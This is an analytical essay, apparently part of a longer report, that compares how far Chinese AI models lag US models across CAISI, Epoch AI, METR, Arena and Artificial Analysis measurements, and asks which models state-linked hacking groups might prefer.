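Here *θ* is the model's ability, *δ* is the task's difficulty and *p* is the chance that the model solves the task. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. The chance is 50% when ability equals difficulty, and it rises towards 100% as ability increases further.

CAISI estimates the models' abilities (*θ*) and the tasks' difficulties (*δ*) by finding the values that best fit a large table of successes and failures. A task that only the strongest models solve gets a high difficulty, and a model that solves many such tasks gets a high ability. The comparison used 35 models and 16 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). CAISI gave equal weight to five domains (hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and to each benchmark within a domain, so that a domain with thousands of questions would not outweigh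 one with a few hundred.

For tasks that take many steps, CAISI ran every model in the same agent framework and capped its use of tokens, the pieces of words that models read and write. The cap was 500,000 weighted tokens on one software benchmark and a million on the longer tasks. CAISI ran its own copy of DeepSeek's weights on cloud servers, using the settings that DeepSeek recommends, so DeepSeek could not secretly forward requests to Claude, as Anthropic accuses it of doing. To check that the copy worked properly, CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's published result on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

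Two of the nine benchmarks in the DeepSeek evaluation were not public. In PortBench, which CAISI built, a model has to rewrite a command-line program in a different programming language. The other was a set of abstract reasoning puzzles from ARC-AGI-2 that only a few outsiders may have seen. Private tests are useful because a public test's questions and answers can end up in a model's training data, whether or not the developer intended it.

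### DeepSeek V4 Pro against three US models

The table shows the share of tasks each model solved and its overall score. It leaves out the hacking benchmark, on which DeepSeek was also far behind GPT-5.5.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| PortBench (software, private) | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
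| FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning, partly private) | 79% | 63% | no result | 46% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| Overall score | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

DeepSeek's model did better than Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics benchmarks and on FrontierScience. It fell behind mostly on PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and hacking. DeepSeek's own report, which features none of these three, puts V4 Pro about level with Opus 4.6.

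All four models solved at least 90% of the competition math problems, so their near tie partly reflects how easy these tests have become. The gap between US and Chinese models is wider on harder problems. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3, a stronger Chinese model from July 2026, solved about 39% of the problems at the hardest level of FrontierMath, a benchmark of expert-level mathematics, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models solved close to 90%.

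### From points to odds

The formula makes it possible to turn a difference in scores into something more concrete. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and under the IRT formula they equal e^(*θ* − *δ*). When two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out, so the better model's odds are higher by the same factor on every task. CAISI scales its scores so that 200 points triple the odds. The factor for any other difference is

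3^(difference ÷ 200).

Digital Today mistakenly reported a tripling of the odds as a tripling of the chance. If a model already solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1, and tripling them gives 3 to 1, or a 75% chance.

GPT-5.5 scores 460 points more than DeepSeek V4 Pro, which multiplies the odds by about 12.5. Opus 4.6 scores 199 points more, which multiplies them by about 3. The effect on the chance of success depends on how hard the task is:

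| Task | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 10% | 25% | 58% |
| Medium | 50% | 75% | 93% |
| Easy | 90% | 96% | 99% |

A test with equal numbers of these three kinds of task would give average scores of 50%, 65% and 83%, close to the pattern on ARC-AGI-2. The differences between the models are much clearer on the hard tasks than on the easy ones. Within CAISI's margins of error, GPT-5.5's chance of solving a medium task is between about 91% and 94%, and Opus 4.6's is between about 71% and 79%.

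DeepSeek V4 Pro therefore trails Opus 4.6 by much less than it trails the best US model. Nearly all the misuse in Anthropic's 2026 report involved Opus or weaker Claude models. The eight-month lag measures how far DeepSeek is behind models like GPT-5.5, so it overstates the advantage of using a US model for someone who can only get one like Opus 4.6.

These figures describe a model's overall ability with a single number, which works poorly for DeepSeek V4 Pro because it did better than Opus 4.6 in mathematics but much worse at rewriting programs. Hackers care about programming skill, so the overall score may understate the disadvantage of using DeepSeek.

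### Objections to CAISI's tests

CAISI's staff may feel pressure to find a large gap between American and Chinese models. CAISI is a US government body, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan directed it to evaluate Chinese models. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called it an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it made clear that "American AI dominates".

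CAISI answers that it committed to its benchmarks beforehand. That rules out picking them by their results, but the choice of benchmarks still affects the size of the measured gap. Hacking and abstract reasoning together make up two-fifths of the overall weight. DeepSeek's result in each rests on a single benchmark, and CAISI estimated the hacking score from only some of the tasks. Giving more weight to science and mathematics would have produced a smaller gap. Epoch AI, an independent research group that uses a different method, also places DeepSeek V4 Pro close to GPT-5, which is the best reply to the charge of bias.

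Outsiders can't check the private tests because they can't see the questions or run them on other models. CAISI has promised to publish a detailed description of PortBench and a longer account of its method. Until then, readers have to trust that PortBench is fair to all models. It is reassuring that a Chinese model and a US model with similar scores on the public SWE-Bench Verified dropped by similar amounts on PortBench. DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 74% to 44%, and GPT-5.4 mini, a small US model, fell from 73% to 41%. PortBench may simply be harder and better at telling strong models from weaker ones, wherever they come from, so DeepSeek's drop doesn't necessarily mean that it trained V4 Pro for the public test.

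CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro's cost with that of only one US model, GPT-5.4 mini, because it excluded US models that did significantly worse than DeepSeek's on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. The calculation covers only tasks that both models solved, and doesn't show what a user would pay for the same work with Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.5. In 2025, by contrast, CAISI found that one US model did similar work for 35% less, on average, than DeepSeek's best. CAISI's willingness to publish the newer result, which favors DeepSeek, suggests that it wasn't determined to make DeepSeek look bad.

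### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most benchmarks are useful for only one to three years before the best models solve nearly everything in them, according to Epoch AI. To follow progress for longer, it joins many benchmarks together in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index uses a relative of CAISI's formula, but applies it to whole benchmarks instead of single tasks:

expected score = σ(*α* × (*C* − *D*)).

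*C* is the model's capability, and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, meaning the capability a model needs to score 50%. The slope *α* is how quickly scores rise with capability. The blogger scaling01 (2026) points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that not every model has to take every test. An old model and a new one can appear on the same scale because other models share tests with each of them.

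Epoch AI sets its scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 points and GPT-5 scores 150. It finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024.

To measure China's lag, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model available on each day and finds the last date on which the leading US model was no better. It treats scores within one point of each other as equal. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. US developers made every model that led Epoch AI's index in that period.

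The 14-month maximum comes from May 2024, when a Chinese model first caught up with GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. Epoch AI notes that GPT-4 had topped the index for about a year, so US progress had been slow. DeepSeek-V2, released that May, was only three or four points behind that month's best US model. Kimi K3 was slightly further behind the leader when it came out in July 2026, at about five points, but its lag was only between four and five months because the leading models were now improving much faster.

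From January to late May 2026, open-weight models were an average of four months behind closed ones, Epoch AI reports. The best open-weight models of the period were Chinese, so this is also a rough measure of China's lag. Epoch's method favors open-weight models. It repeatedly drew random samples from its benchmark scores, recalculated the index from each, and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat an older closed model in at least 5% of the samples. When Epoch instead required the open model's best estimate to be higher, the lag grew to six months. The average gap was eight points, which at 14 points a year corresponds to nearly seven months.

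### Why the lags differ

CAISI and Epoch AI largely agree on how capable DeepSeek V4 Pro is. CAISI found that it performs about as well as GPT-5, and it scores 149.2 on Epoch's index, compared with 150 for GPT-5. Much of the difference between "eight months" and "four months" comes from how they count the lag.

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, eight and a half months before DeepSeek released V4 Pro. But GPT-5 led the index until 7 October, when GPT-5 Pro overtook it. Epoch's rule for comparing the two countries measures the lag from that date, which puts V4 Pro six and a half months behind. The rule treats differences of up to one point as a tie, and GPT-5 Pro scored 1.05 points above V4 Pro. If the difference had been 0.05 points smaller, the lag would have been about five months. V4 Pro's score also has a margin of error of about two points either way, so no estimate of this kind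 is accurate to the month.

Epoch also tracks the best model at any given time, regardless of developer, while CAISI tested one model from DeepSeek. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released four days before V4 Pro, scores 151.0 on the index, and its lag was five months under the same rule. According to Digital Today, the best Chinese model in CAISI's comparison before V4 Pro was the older Kimi K2.5.

The choice of tests also tends to shorten the lag measured by Epoch's index. Epoch AI warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than closed models, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. It adds that US companies sometimes withhold their best models, which the index misses. Epoch therefore thinks its estimate of the lag may be too low.

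The measured lag also depends on the date, because it grows every day until the follower's next release, then drops suddenly. On 15 July 2026 the best Chinese model on the index was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, and Epoch's rule gives a lag of about seven months, in line with China's average since 2023. The next day Moonshot released Kimi K3, and the lag fell to a little over four months. Someone who measured only on the second day could report that China was catching up fast.

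### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. For most tasks, it pays skilled people to do the work and records how long they take. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve showing how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists GPT-5's time horizon as about 2 hours and 17 minutes. This figure is the time a person would need, and the agent is usually several times faster.

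In 2025 METR evaluated six DeepSeek and Qwen models on tasks of this kind, mostly software work. It found that DeepSeek's models from mid-2025 were about as capable as the best models from late 2024, a lag of a little over six months. This is close to Epoch's average of seven months, although the tasks were different.

METR has measured few Chinese models since. It added Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, but its updates up to May 2026 list no later Chinese model. METR says its capacity is limited and readers should not treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models. Open-weight models take extra work, because METR has to find a company that runs them correctly and keeps no copy of its private tasks. Unlike CAISI, METR also chooses and adjusts an agent framework for each model. This takes longer, but lowers the risk that a model scores badly only because the framework doesn't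 suit it.

The forum user louismegatron used METR's older data to ask how much a second attempt would help. If a model solves a task with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For several pairs of models from 2025, louismegatron concluded that two attempts by the Chinese model did about as well as one by its US rival and cost less. CAISI's newer scores give a similar result. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, two attempts give it a 75% chance of solving the task at least once, the same as one attempt by Opus 4.6. Four attempts give it a 94% chance, slightly higher than one attempt by GPT-5.5.

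Repeated attempts help only if the model has some chance of succeeding on each one. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third, so repetition helps only with the rest. A hacker also has to recognise which attempt succeeded, and every failed attack gives the victim another chance to notice. Extra attempts are most useful for work that hackers can do on their own computers, such as writing and testing an attack program before they use it.

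### Results since July 2026

Kimi K3 renewed the argument about how far behind China is. When Moonshot announced it on 16 July, it was by far the largest open-weight model, with 2.8 trillion parameters. scaling01 calculated a preliminary index score that put it between two OpenAI models from February and March, which meant a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. Epoch later gave it a higher score, 157.3, still between the same two models. scaling01 also fitted a trend line to each country's best models and got a slightly longer lag of about six months.

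Others thought the lag was shorter. The newsletter Interconnects estimated that it had fallen from 6–9 months to perhaps 3–5. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute titled a report "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Kimi K3 comes close to the best US models on some public rankings, but its FrontierMath result and its distance from the top of Epoch's index show that it has not caught up on every measure.

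The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has also published an estimate. NDTV reports its finding that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro perform about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. A second government institute has therefore found a shorter lag than CAISI for a group that includes the same DeepSeek model. (CAISI has tested Kimi K3 as well, but published results only for hacking.)

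| Estimate | Models compared | Period | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and best US model | 2023 to 2025 | 7 on average; range 4 to 14 |
| METR | DeepSeek's models and the best overall | Mid-2025 | Somewhat more than 6 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and best closed model | January to May 2026 | 4 on average; 6 under a stricter rule |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the best US models | April 2026 | About 8 |
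| UK AISI, in NDTV | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and closed models | 2026 | 4 to 7 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 and the best US models | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3; about 6 from trend lines |
| Interconnects | Kimi K3 and the best US models | July 2026 | 3 to 5 |

All seven estimates put the Chinese models behind, and the current ones all put the gap at between three and eight months. The estimates are not fully independent, because scaling01 used Epoch's method and much of its data. But CAISI, Epoch and METR used different tasks and statistics, and all three still found the Chinese models behind. These comparisons are much better evidence of a capability gap than any hacker's choice of model.

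These lags all describe the past, so they don't predict how long a Chinese developer will need to match today's best US model. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warns of a lag of up to nine months.

Both countries' developers have released stronger models since these estimates. Willison notes that in Moonshot's own tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro performed roughly as well as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, but a developer's own figures can't replace a controlled comparison. *DAYJOB*, a benchmark from Surge AI, which supplies data to AI developers, covers some fairly recent models on one kind of office work. On tax tasks, GLM-5.3 scored 21.4% and Qwen3.8-Max 20.3%, close to the 22% of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Kimi K3 scored 13.4% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 6.9%. The Chinese models' scores differ from one another much more than GLM-5.3's differs from GPT-6.1 Sol's,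 so whether Chinese models are behind on a particular job can depend heavily on which one is tested.

### The models that hackers could choose from

Epoch's scores can also be used to compare the models available when hackers were choosing. Anthropic doesn't say which Claude model GTG-1002 used, but its best public model in mid-September 2025 was Opus 4.1.

| Date | Claude models | Chinese models |
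|---|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Opus 4.1: 144.4; Sonnet 4: 142.3 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking: 144.8; Kimi K2: 140.6 |
| Mid-June 2026 | Fable 5: 162.5; Opus 4.8: 157.7; Sonnet 4.6: 152.2; Haiku 4.5: 143.0 | Qwen3.7-Max: 153.6; GLM-5.2: 152.0; DeepSeek V4 Pro: 149.2 |
| Early August 2026 | Opus 5: 161.6; Sonnet 5: 155.9 | Kimi K3: 157.3; Qwen3.8-Max: 156.4; DeepSeek V4 Flash: 154.4 |

Claude Opus 4.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking were level within the margin of error on Epoch AI's index in September 2025. The Qwen model had been publicly available to download since July. GPT-5, the best US model, scored more than five points higher than both. If GTG-1002 had wanted the highest general ability, GPT-5 would have been a better choice than Claude.

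CAISI's results from the same period are less favourable to the Chinese models. CAISI tested DeepSeek V3.1, from August 2025, and Claude Opus 4, from that May. DeepSeek V3.1 did better on competition mathematics, with 78% against 67% on one benchmark, and the two were level on difficult science questions. Opus 4 solved 67% of the tasks on SWE-Bench Verified, which has models repair real software, while DeepSeek V3.1 solved 55%. CAISI found that even Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released two months after Anthropic caught GTG-1002, solved only 56%. Opus 4 also beat DeepSeek V3.1 on both hacking benchmarks, by 30 percentage points on one and seven on the other.

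Running an attack through an agent framework is more like repairing software than taking a mathematics exam, so GTG-1002 may have gained a real advantage from using Claude, even though the overall index suggests otherwise. On software repair, Claude's odds of success are about 1.7 times those of DeepSeek V3.1, a difference that a second attempt could often make up for.

By mid-June 2026, Claude's lead on the index was clearer. Opus 4.8, the main model of the Chinese-speaking group that CrowdStrike studied, was about four points ahead of the best Chinese model and more than eight ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Sonnet 4.6, which the group also used, scored no higher than GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 matched Opus 4.8 in July. TeamT5 believes hackers find Kimi K3 too expensive, but at the end of July DeepSeek released an update of its smaller V4 Flash, which scores within a point of Opus 4.6.

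## Public leaderboards, developers' own scores and the Qwen family

In controlled comparisons, the best Chinese models are three to eight months behind, but news stories often describe the gap as 2 to 6%, which sounds negligible. Those percentages come from two public rankings, one based on users' votes and the other on test questions, and they can't be converted directly into months.

### Where the percentages come from

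The performance gap between US and Chinese models has "effectively closed", according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field. In March 2026, the best US model led by only 2.7% on Arena, a website where people send a request to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points, and the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464.

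A percentage means little here, because such ratings have no natural zero. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the order and the distances would stay the same, but the gap would shrink to 1.6%. Only the difference in points matters. On the standard chess scale, the chance that a voter prefers the higher-rated model is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*D* ÷ 400)),

where *D* is the difference. For 39 points, the chance is 56%, so voters would prefer the Chinese model's answer in about 44 of every 100 comparisons. In May 2023, GPT-4 led the best open-weight model by 174 points. Stanford HAI gives that lead as 15.2%, and the formula turns it into a 73% chance.

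Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the news company Bloomberg, supplied the other figures. It put the gap at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10 to 15% over the previous 12 months, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October the gap was 3%, based on scores from LiveBench, a collection of questions, puzzles and tasks. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%* (2026). The June figure apparently comes from LiveBench too.

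The difference of 2.3 points is about 3% of the higher score. It would be equally fair to say that DeepSeek's model lost 14% more points, 18.9 against 16.6. Only three of LiveBench's top 15 models were Chinese, and Robert Lea, the Bloomberg Intelligence analyst behind the figure, cautioned that such rankings keep changing.

The 3% and the 2.7% measure different things. One reflects voters' preferences in March and the other reflects test scores in September. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) cites both in the same article, which makes them look like two measurements of the same thing.

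### How a few per cent can be several months

Suppose a test has 100 questions, and the best US and Chinese models both answer all 85 of the easy ones correctly. Of the 15 hard questions, the US model solves nine and the Chinese model six. Their overall scores are 94 and 91, a difference of about 3%, but on the hard questions alone they score 60% and 40%. If the US developer already had a model that scored 91 six months earlier, the Chinese model is six months behind, whether or not the easy questions count.

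Votes can hide a difference in the same way. Suppose people send 100 requests, and both models handle 90 of them equally well. Voters then choose by tone or layout, and split 45 to 45. Even if the US model gives the better answer to all ten hard requests, it wins only 55 to 45, which corresponds to a lead of 35 points. That is close to the 39 points in Stanford's figure. (Stanford HAI used a version of Arena's ranking that corrects for style, but no correction can reveal which model is more capable when both answers are equally good.)

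Arena's ratings from August 2026 suggest that something like this happens. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5 first with 1,509 points, the older Opus 4.6 second with 1,505 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max fifth with 1,496. On Epoch AI's index, Fable 5 is about eight points ahead of Opus 4.6, which equals roughly seven months of progress at the average rate. If Arena's voters can hardly tell these two Claude models apart, a Chinese model within 13 points of Fable 5 could still be months behind it.

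Estimates of the lag in months also vary with the test. In July, Kimi K3 scored 57 on the combined index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Opus 4.8, released 49 days earlier, had scored 56, and Fable 5, released 37 days earlier, had scored 60. From these results, scaling01 calculated a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months, compared with 4.4 to 5.3 months using Epoch's method. Artificial Analysis set the weights of its tests by hand and gave 58% of the total to agent tasks and short programming problems, which suited Kimi K3. In hard mathematics, Kimi K3 was still behind the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro.

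### Artificial Analysis's current ranking

On 27 October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced several of the tests in its index. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 3 points behind the leader on the old set of tests and 12 points behind on the new one, although the models were the same.

The gap had already changed a lot that year. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked the best open-weight models 16 points behind Fable 5 in June and Kimi K3 three points behind in July. The December scores come from 虎嗅网's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article by a Chinese technology commentator.

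| Date | Leading US model | Best Chinese model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5: 60 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M3: 44 (open-weight only) | 16 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5: 60 | Kimi K3: 57 | 3 |
| October 2026, new tests | Claude Opus 5.5: 58 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 46 | 12 |
| 8 December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2: 65 | MiniMax-M4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro: 47 | 18 |

The first two rows use the old tests, and the last two use the new ones. Between October and December, the best US score rose by seven points and the best Chinese score by one, so the gap did grow on this measure. In December, the top ten models were all from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. MiniMax-M4 came 12th.

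The index's result for DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, the model behind the 3% headline, is also very different. An October update of the model scored 32, 26 points below Opus 5.5 and four below Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5. LiveBench and Artificial Analysis tested nearly the same model within weeks of each other. The new index has more long tasks, and on one set of scientific research tasks GPT-6 Astra passed 63% and V4.1-Flash passed 13%.

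The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest score, 67%, on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work. That skill is useful to hackers, so the 12-point gap in the overall score may overstate what they would lose by using Kimi. Scores also depend on the effort setting. Opus 5.5 scored 58 at its highest setting and 35 at its lowest, which cost about a tenth as much. Someone who runs Claude at low effort to save money may therefore get little more from it than from V4.1-Flash at full effort.

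It is no longer safe to assume that Chinese models are cheaper, either. According to 虎嗅网's article, the average task cost $5.08 with Z.ai's GLM-5.4, which scored 42, and $1.01 with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, which scored 57. GLM-5.4 was cheaper than Opus 5.5 at full effort, which cost $10.04, but anyone free to choose would get better results for less money from OpenAI. This comparison applies to people who pay by the request. A hacking unit that already owns the hardware to run an open-weight model would have different costs.

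### What developers publish about their own models

When developers announce a model, they usually publish its test results beside those of rival models. They choose the tests and often run them with their own software and settings. Stanford HAI notes several cases in which models did worse in independent tests than their developers had reported.

Moonshot's own table for Kimi K3 covered 35 tests. Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, but Fable 5 on only 12. Its results on Artificial Analysis's outside index were similar but slightly less favorable. Kimi K3 scored one point above Opus 4.8, two below GPT-5.6 Sol and three below Fable 5.

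scaling01 looked at what Moonshot had left out. Twelve of the 35 tests were about images and 12 about agent work. Moonshot included no test of hacking, biology, chemistry or long documents, and no demanding mathematics. None of the published scores needs to be wrong for such a selection to mislead. If a model is ahead in two fields and behind in three others, its developer can make it look like the leader by testing mainly the two. A count of wins also gives a narrow win the same weight as a heavy defeat.

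DeepSeek's table for V4 Pro had a similar bias, since it left out the tests on which CAISI found the model furthest behind.

Alibaba has also made bold comparisons. In August it presented Qwen3.8-Max as comparable to Fable 5 and sometimes better, according to ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Unveils Its Largest AI Model Yet As China Closes The Gap* (2026), though its results showed the model behind on some tests of general reasoning. Soon afterwards, Artificial Analysis updated its index, giving Fable 5 a score of 50 and the downloadable version of Qwen3.8-Max 40. In November, Alibaba said that Qwen4-Max had outperformed Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro in coding, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). In Alibaba's full table, however, Qwen4-Max came first on four of 16 tests, and Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra or Kimi K3.1 led the other 12.

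### Leaked questions

A model trained on a public test's questions can recall the answers without being able to solve new problems of the same kind. The US data company Scale AI tested for this by writing new questions in the style of GSM8K, a well-known test of school mathematics. Some models scored up to about eight percentage points lower on the new questions, according to 网易's *中国AI被美国榜单坑惨了！换张中国考卷，千问、Kimi排名当场反转* (2026). An advantage of that size could easily create or hide a gap of 3%.

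US models benefit from leaks as well. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the programming test SWE-bench Verified partly because leading models could reproduce the human-written solutions. Leaks distort the comparison between countries only if one country's models benefit more. Epoch AI suspects that open-weight models do.

The gap between US and Chinese models on Artificial Analysis's index widened in October, when the company raised the share of private questions or answers from 45 to 60% and also made the tasks longer and harder. Some readers took the wider gap as proof that Chinese developers had trained for the old tests, but the harder tasks could also explain it. The widest gaps were on the scientific research tasks and a revised version of the public test Humanity's Last Exam, neither of which the company describes as private. Chinese models therefore seem to have had real trouble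 with the harder work, whatever effect leaked questions had on their earlier scores.

FrontierCode 2.0 is a cleaner test because its programming tasks are private and Artificial Analysis ran it on the day it came out. An attempt passes only if the software's maintainers would accept the change. Opus 5.5 passed 46%, while V4.1-Flash, the best Chinese model at the time, passed 28%. MiniMax-M4 has since reached 33%, ahead of GLM-5.4 (28%), Qwen4-Max (26%) and Kimi K3.1 Pro (25%), according to IT之家's *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026).

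### The Qwen family

Alibaba's Qwen models matter to the argument about hackers because anyone can get one for free in almost any size. The Qwen3 generation ranges from 0.6 billion parameters, small enough for a phone, to 235 billion, which needs a server. 虎嗅网's *别再问追没追上* (June 2026) reports that most Qwen3 sizes have at least a million downloads on Hugging Face, some have more than ten million, and the small ones are especially popular. It also cites a Hugging Face report that Chinese models accounted for about 41% of all downloads over a year.

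Many people then adapt the models. Some compress them to run on weaker computers, and others train them further for a special purpose, as Airbnb and the Chinese military contractor DataExa did with Qwen. The essay reports that these adapted versions account for a growing share of downloads. Download figures show that Qwen is available, cheap and easy to change, but not that it is better than Claude, which nobody can download. One company's servers may also fetch the same file many times, which inflates the count.

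Larger Qwen models reduce computation by using only part of the network for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30 billion parameters but uses about three billion at a time, so it can run at a usable speed on a home computer whose graphics card has eight gigabytes of memory. The family is also good at Chinese text and at reading documents. One user had Qwen2.5-VL extract information from 1,000 documents and found it about 75% accurate, close to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Most of the essay's evidence comes from individual users like this one, whose tasks and equipment differ.

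The strongest Qwen models carry the name Max:

| Model | Parameters (in use per token) | Weights | Outside results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | not published | closed | Best Chinese model on Epoch AI's index in mid-June 2026 |
| Qwen3.8-Max, August 2026 | 2.4 trillion (95 billion) | open | Fifth on Arena; 16.7% on Surge AI's senior programmer test |
| Qwen4-Max, November 2026 | 2.4 trillion (71 billion) | closed | 15th on Artificial Analysis's index |

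Surge AI's test has 60 tasks that require the judgement of a senior programmer, such as spotting when code that works is still a bad idea. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 50.6%. Two Chinese models, Qwen3.8-Max and the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro, tied slightly ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 16.1%. Anthropic's lead over Google on this test is as large as its lead over the Chinese models, so only one or two US companies may be ahead of China.

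Alibaba redesigned much of the network for Qwen4-Max, mainly to make it cheaper. The developer forum post *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026) reports that the average cost per task on Alibaba's internal office test fell from $4.43 to $1.67. On Artificial Analysis's index, the model ranks between Kimi K3.1 Pro (47 points) and GLM-5.4 (42 points).

Alibaba had long published the weights of strong smaller models while keeping its Max models closed. According to the forum post, Qwen3.8-Max was the first Max model whose weights it published, in August. Stan contrasts the closed weights of Qwen4-Max with Alibaba's earlier openness, but keeping them closed is a return to its usual practice. Alibaba plans to publish only smaller Qwen4 models. One of them, Qwen4 35B A3B, scores 25 in Artificial Analysis' *Nanbeige4.3-3B is the highest scoring open weights model under 20B total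 parameters* (2026), far below Qwen4-Max.

### What open-weight comparisons leave out

Researchers often measure China's lag by comparing the best open-weight model with the best closed one, which overstates the lag when the best Chinese model is closed. The method was reasonable while Chinese developers released the weights of their best models. In March 2026, the leading open-weight model on Arena, GLM-5, was ten points below ByteDance's closed model. In mid-June, Qwen3.7-Max was 1.6 points ahead of GLM-5.2 on Epoch's index, equivalent to about six weeks of progress.

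Delays in publishing weights can have a larger effect. When Artificial Analysis launched its new index in October, Moonshot was already selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro but had not yet published the weights. Counting only models with published weights would have lowered China's best score from 46 to 32. Artificial Analysis' page on MiniMax-M4 lists that model as proprietary too, but excluding only that model would not change the top score, because Kimi K3.1 Pro also scored 46.

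The right comparison depends on the question. An estimate of what Chinese developers can build has to include their closed models. But a hacker who wants no AI company to hold records of an attack can use only models with published weights, so the larger gap is the relevant one in that case.

Testing only one Chinese developer's models can mislead in the same way. Gul (2026) argues in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that dozens of Chinese companies make competitive models and that each may lead in a different field. The December scores are consistent with this, as Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best Chinese model for command-line work and MiniMax-M4 was the best for changes to real software. A user who picks the right model for each job faces a smaller gap than one who relies on DeepSeek for everything.

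### Chinese views of the gap

Chinese experts disagree on how far behind their country is. Zhang Yaqin, who founded an AI institute at Tsinghua University, told China Daily that before DeepSeek's breakthrough the gap was two or three years, and that it had since fallen to two or three months. Yu Xiaohui, former president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), called Chinese models broadly comparable in basic abilities and sometimes better in Chinese, but weaker in demanding reasoning and tool use. MiniMax's head of developer relations, Ryan Lee, said he would not promise that even the company's next model, M4.1, would surpass Claude Opus 5.5.

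The June essay on 虎嗅网 has the most detailed explanation. Its author thinks Chinese models are clever enough but not reliable enough. They do well on single questions and short programming jobs, but lose track in work that takes hours, touches many files or needs many tools. The author expects them to need another one to two years to match US models at long programming tasks, much longer than Zhang's two or three months.

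Long tasks could magnify a small difference between models. Suppose a job has 50 steps, and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes the job with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. A model that gets each step right 97% of the time finishes with probability 0.97⁵⁰, or about 22%. A test of single steps would show a gap of only two percentage points. Real agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes, which makes the effect smaller. But breaking into many systems still takes many steps, so a state hacker may gain much more from the better model than a small difference in test scores suggests.

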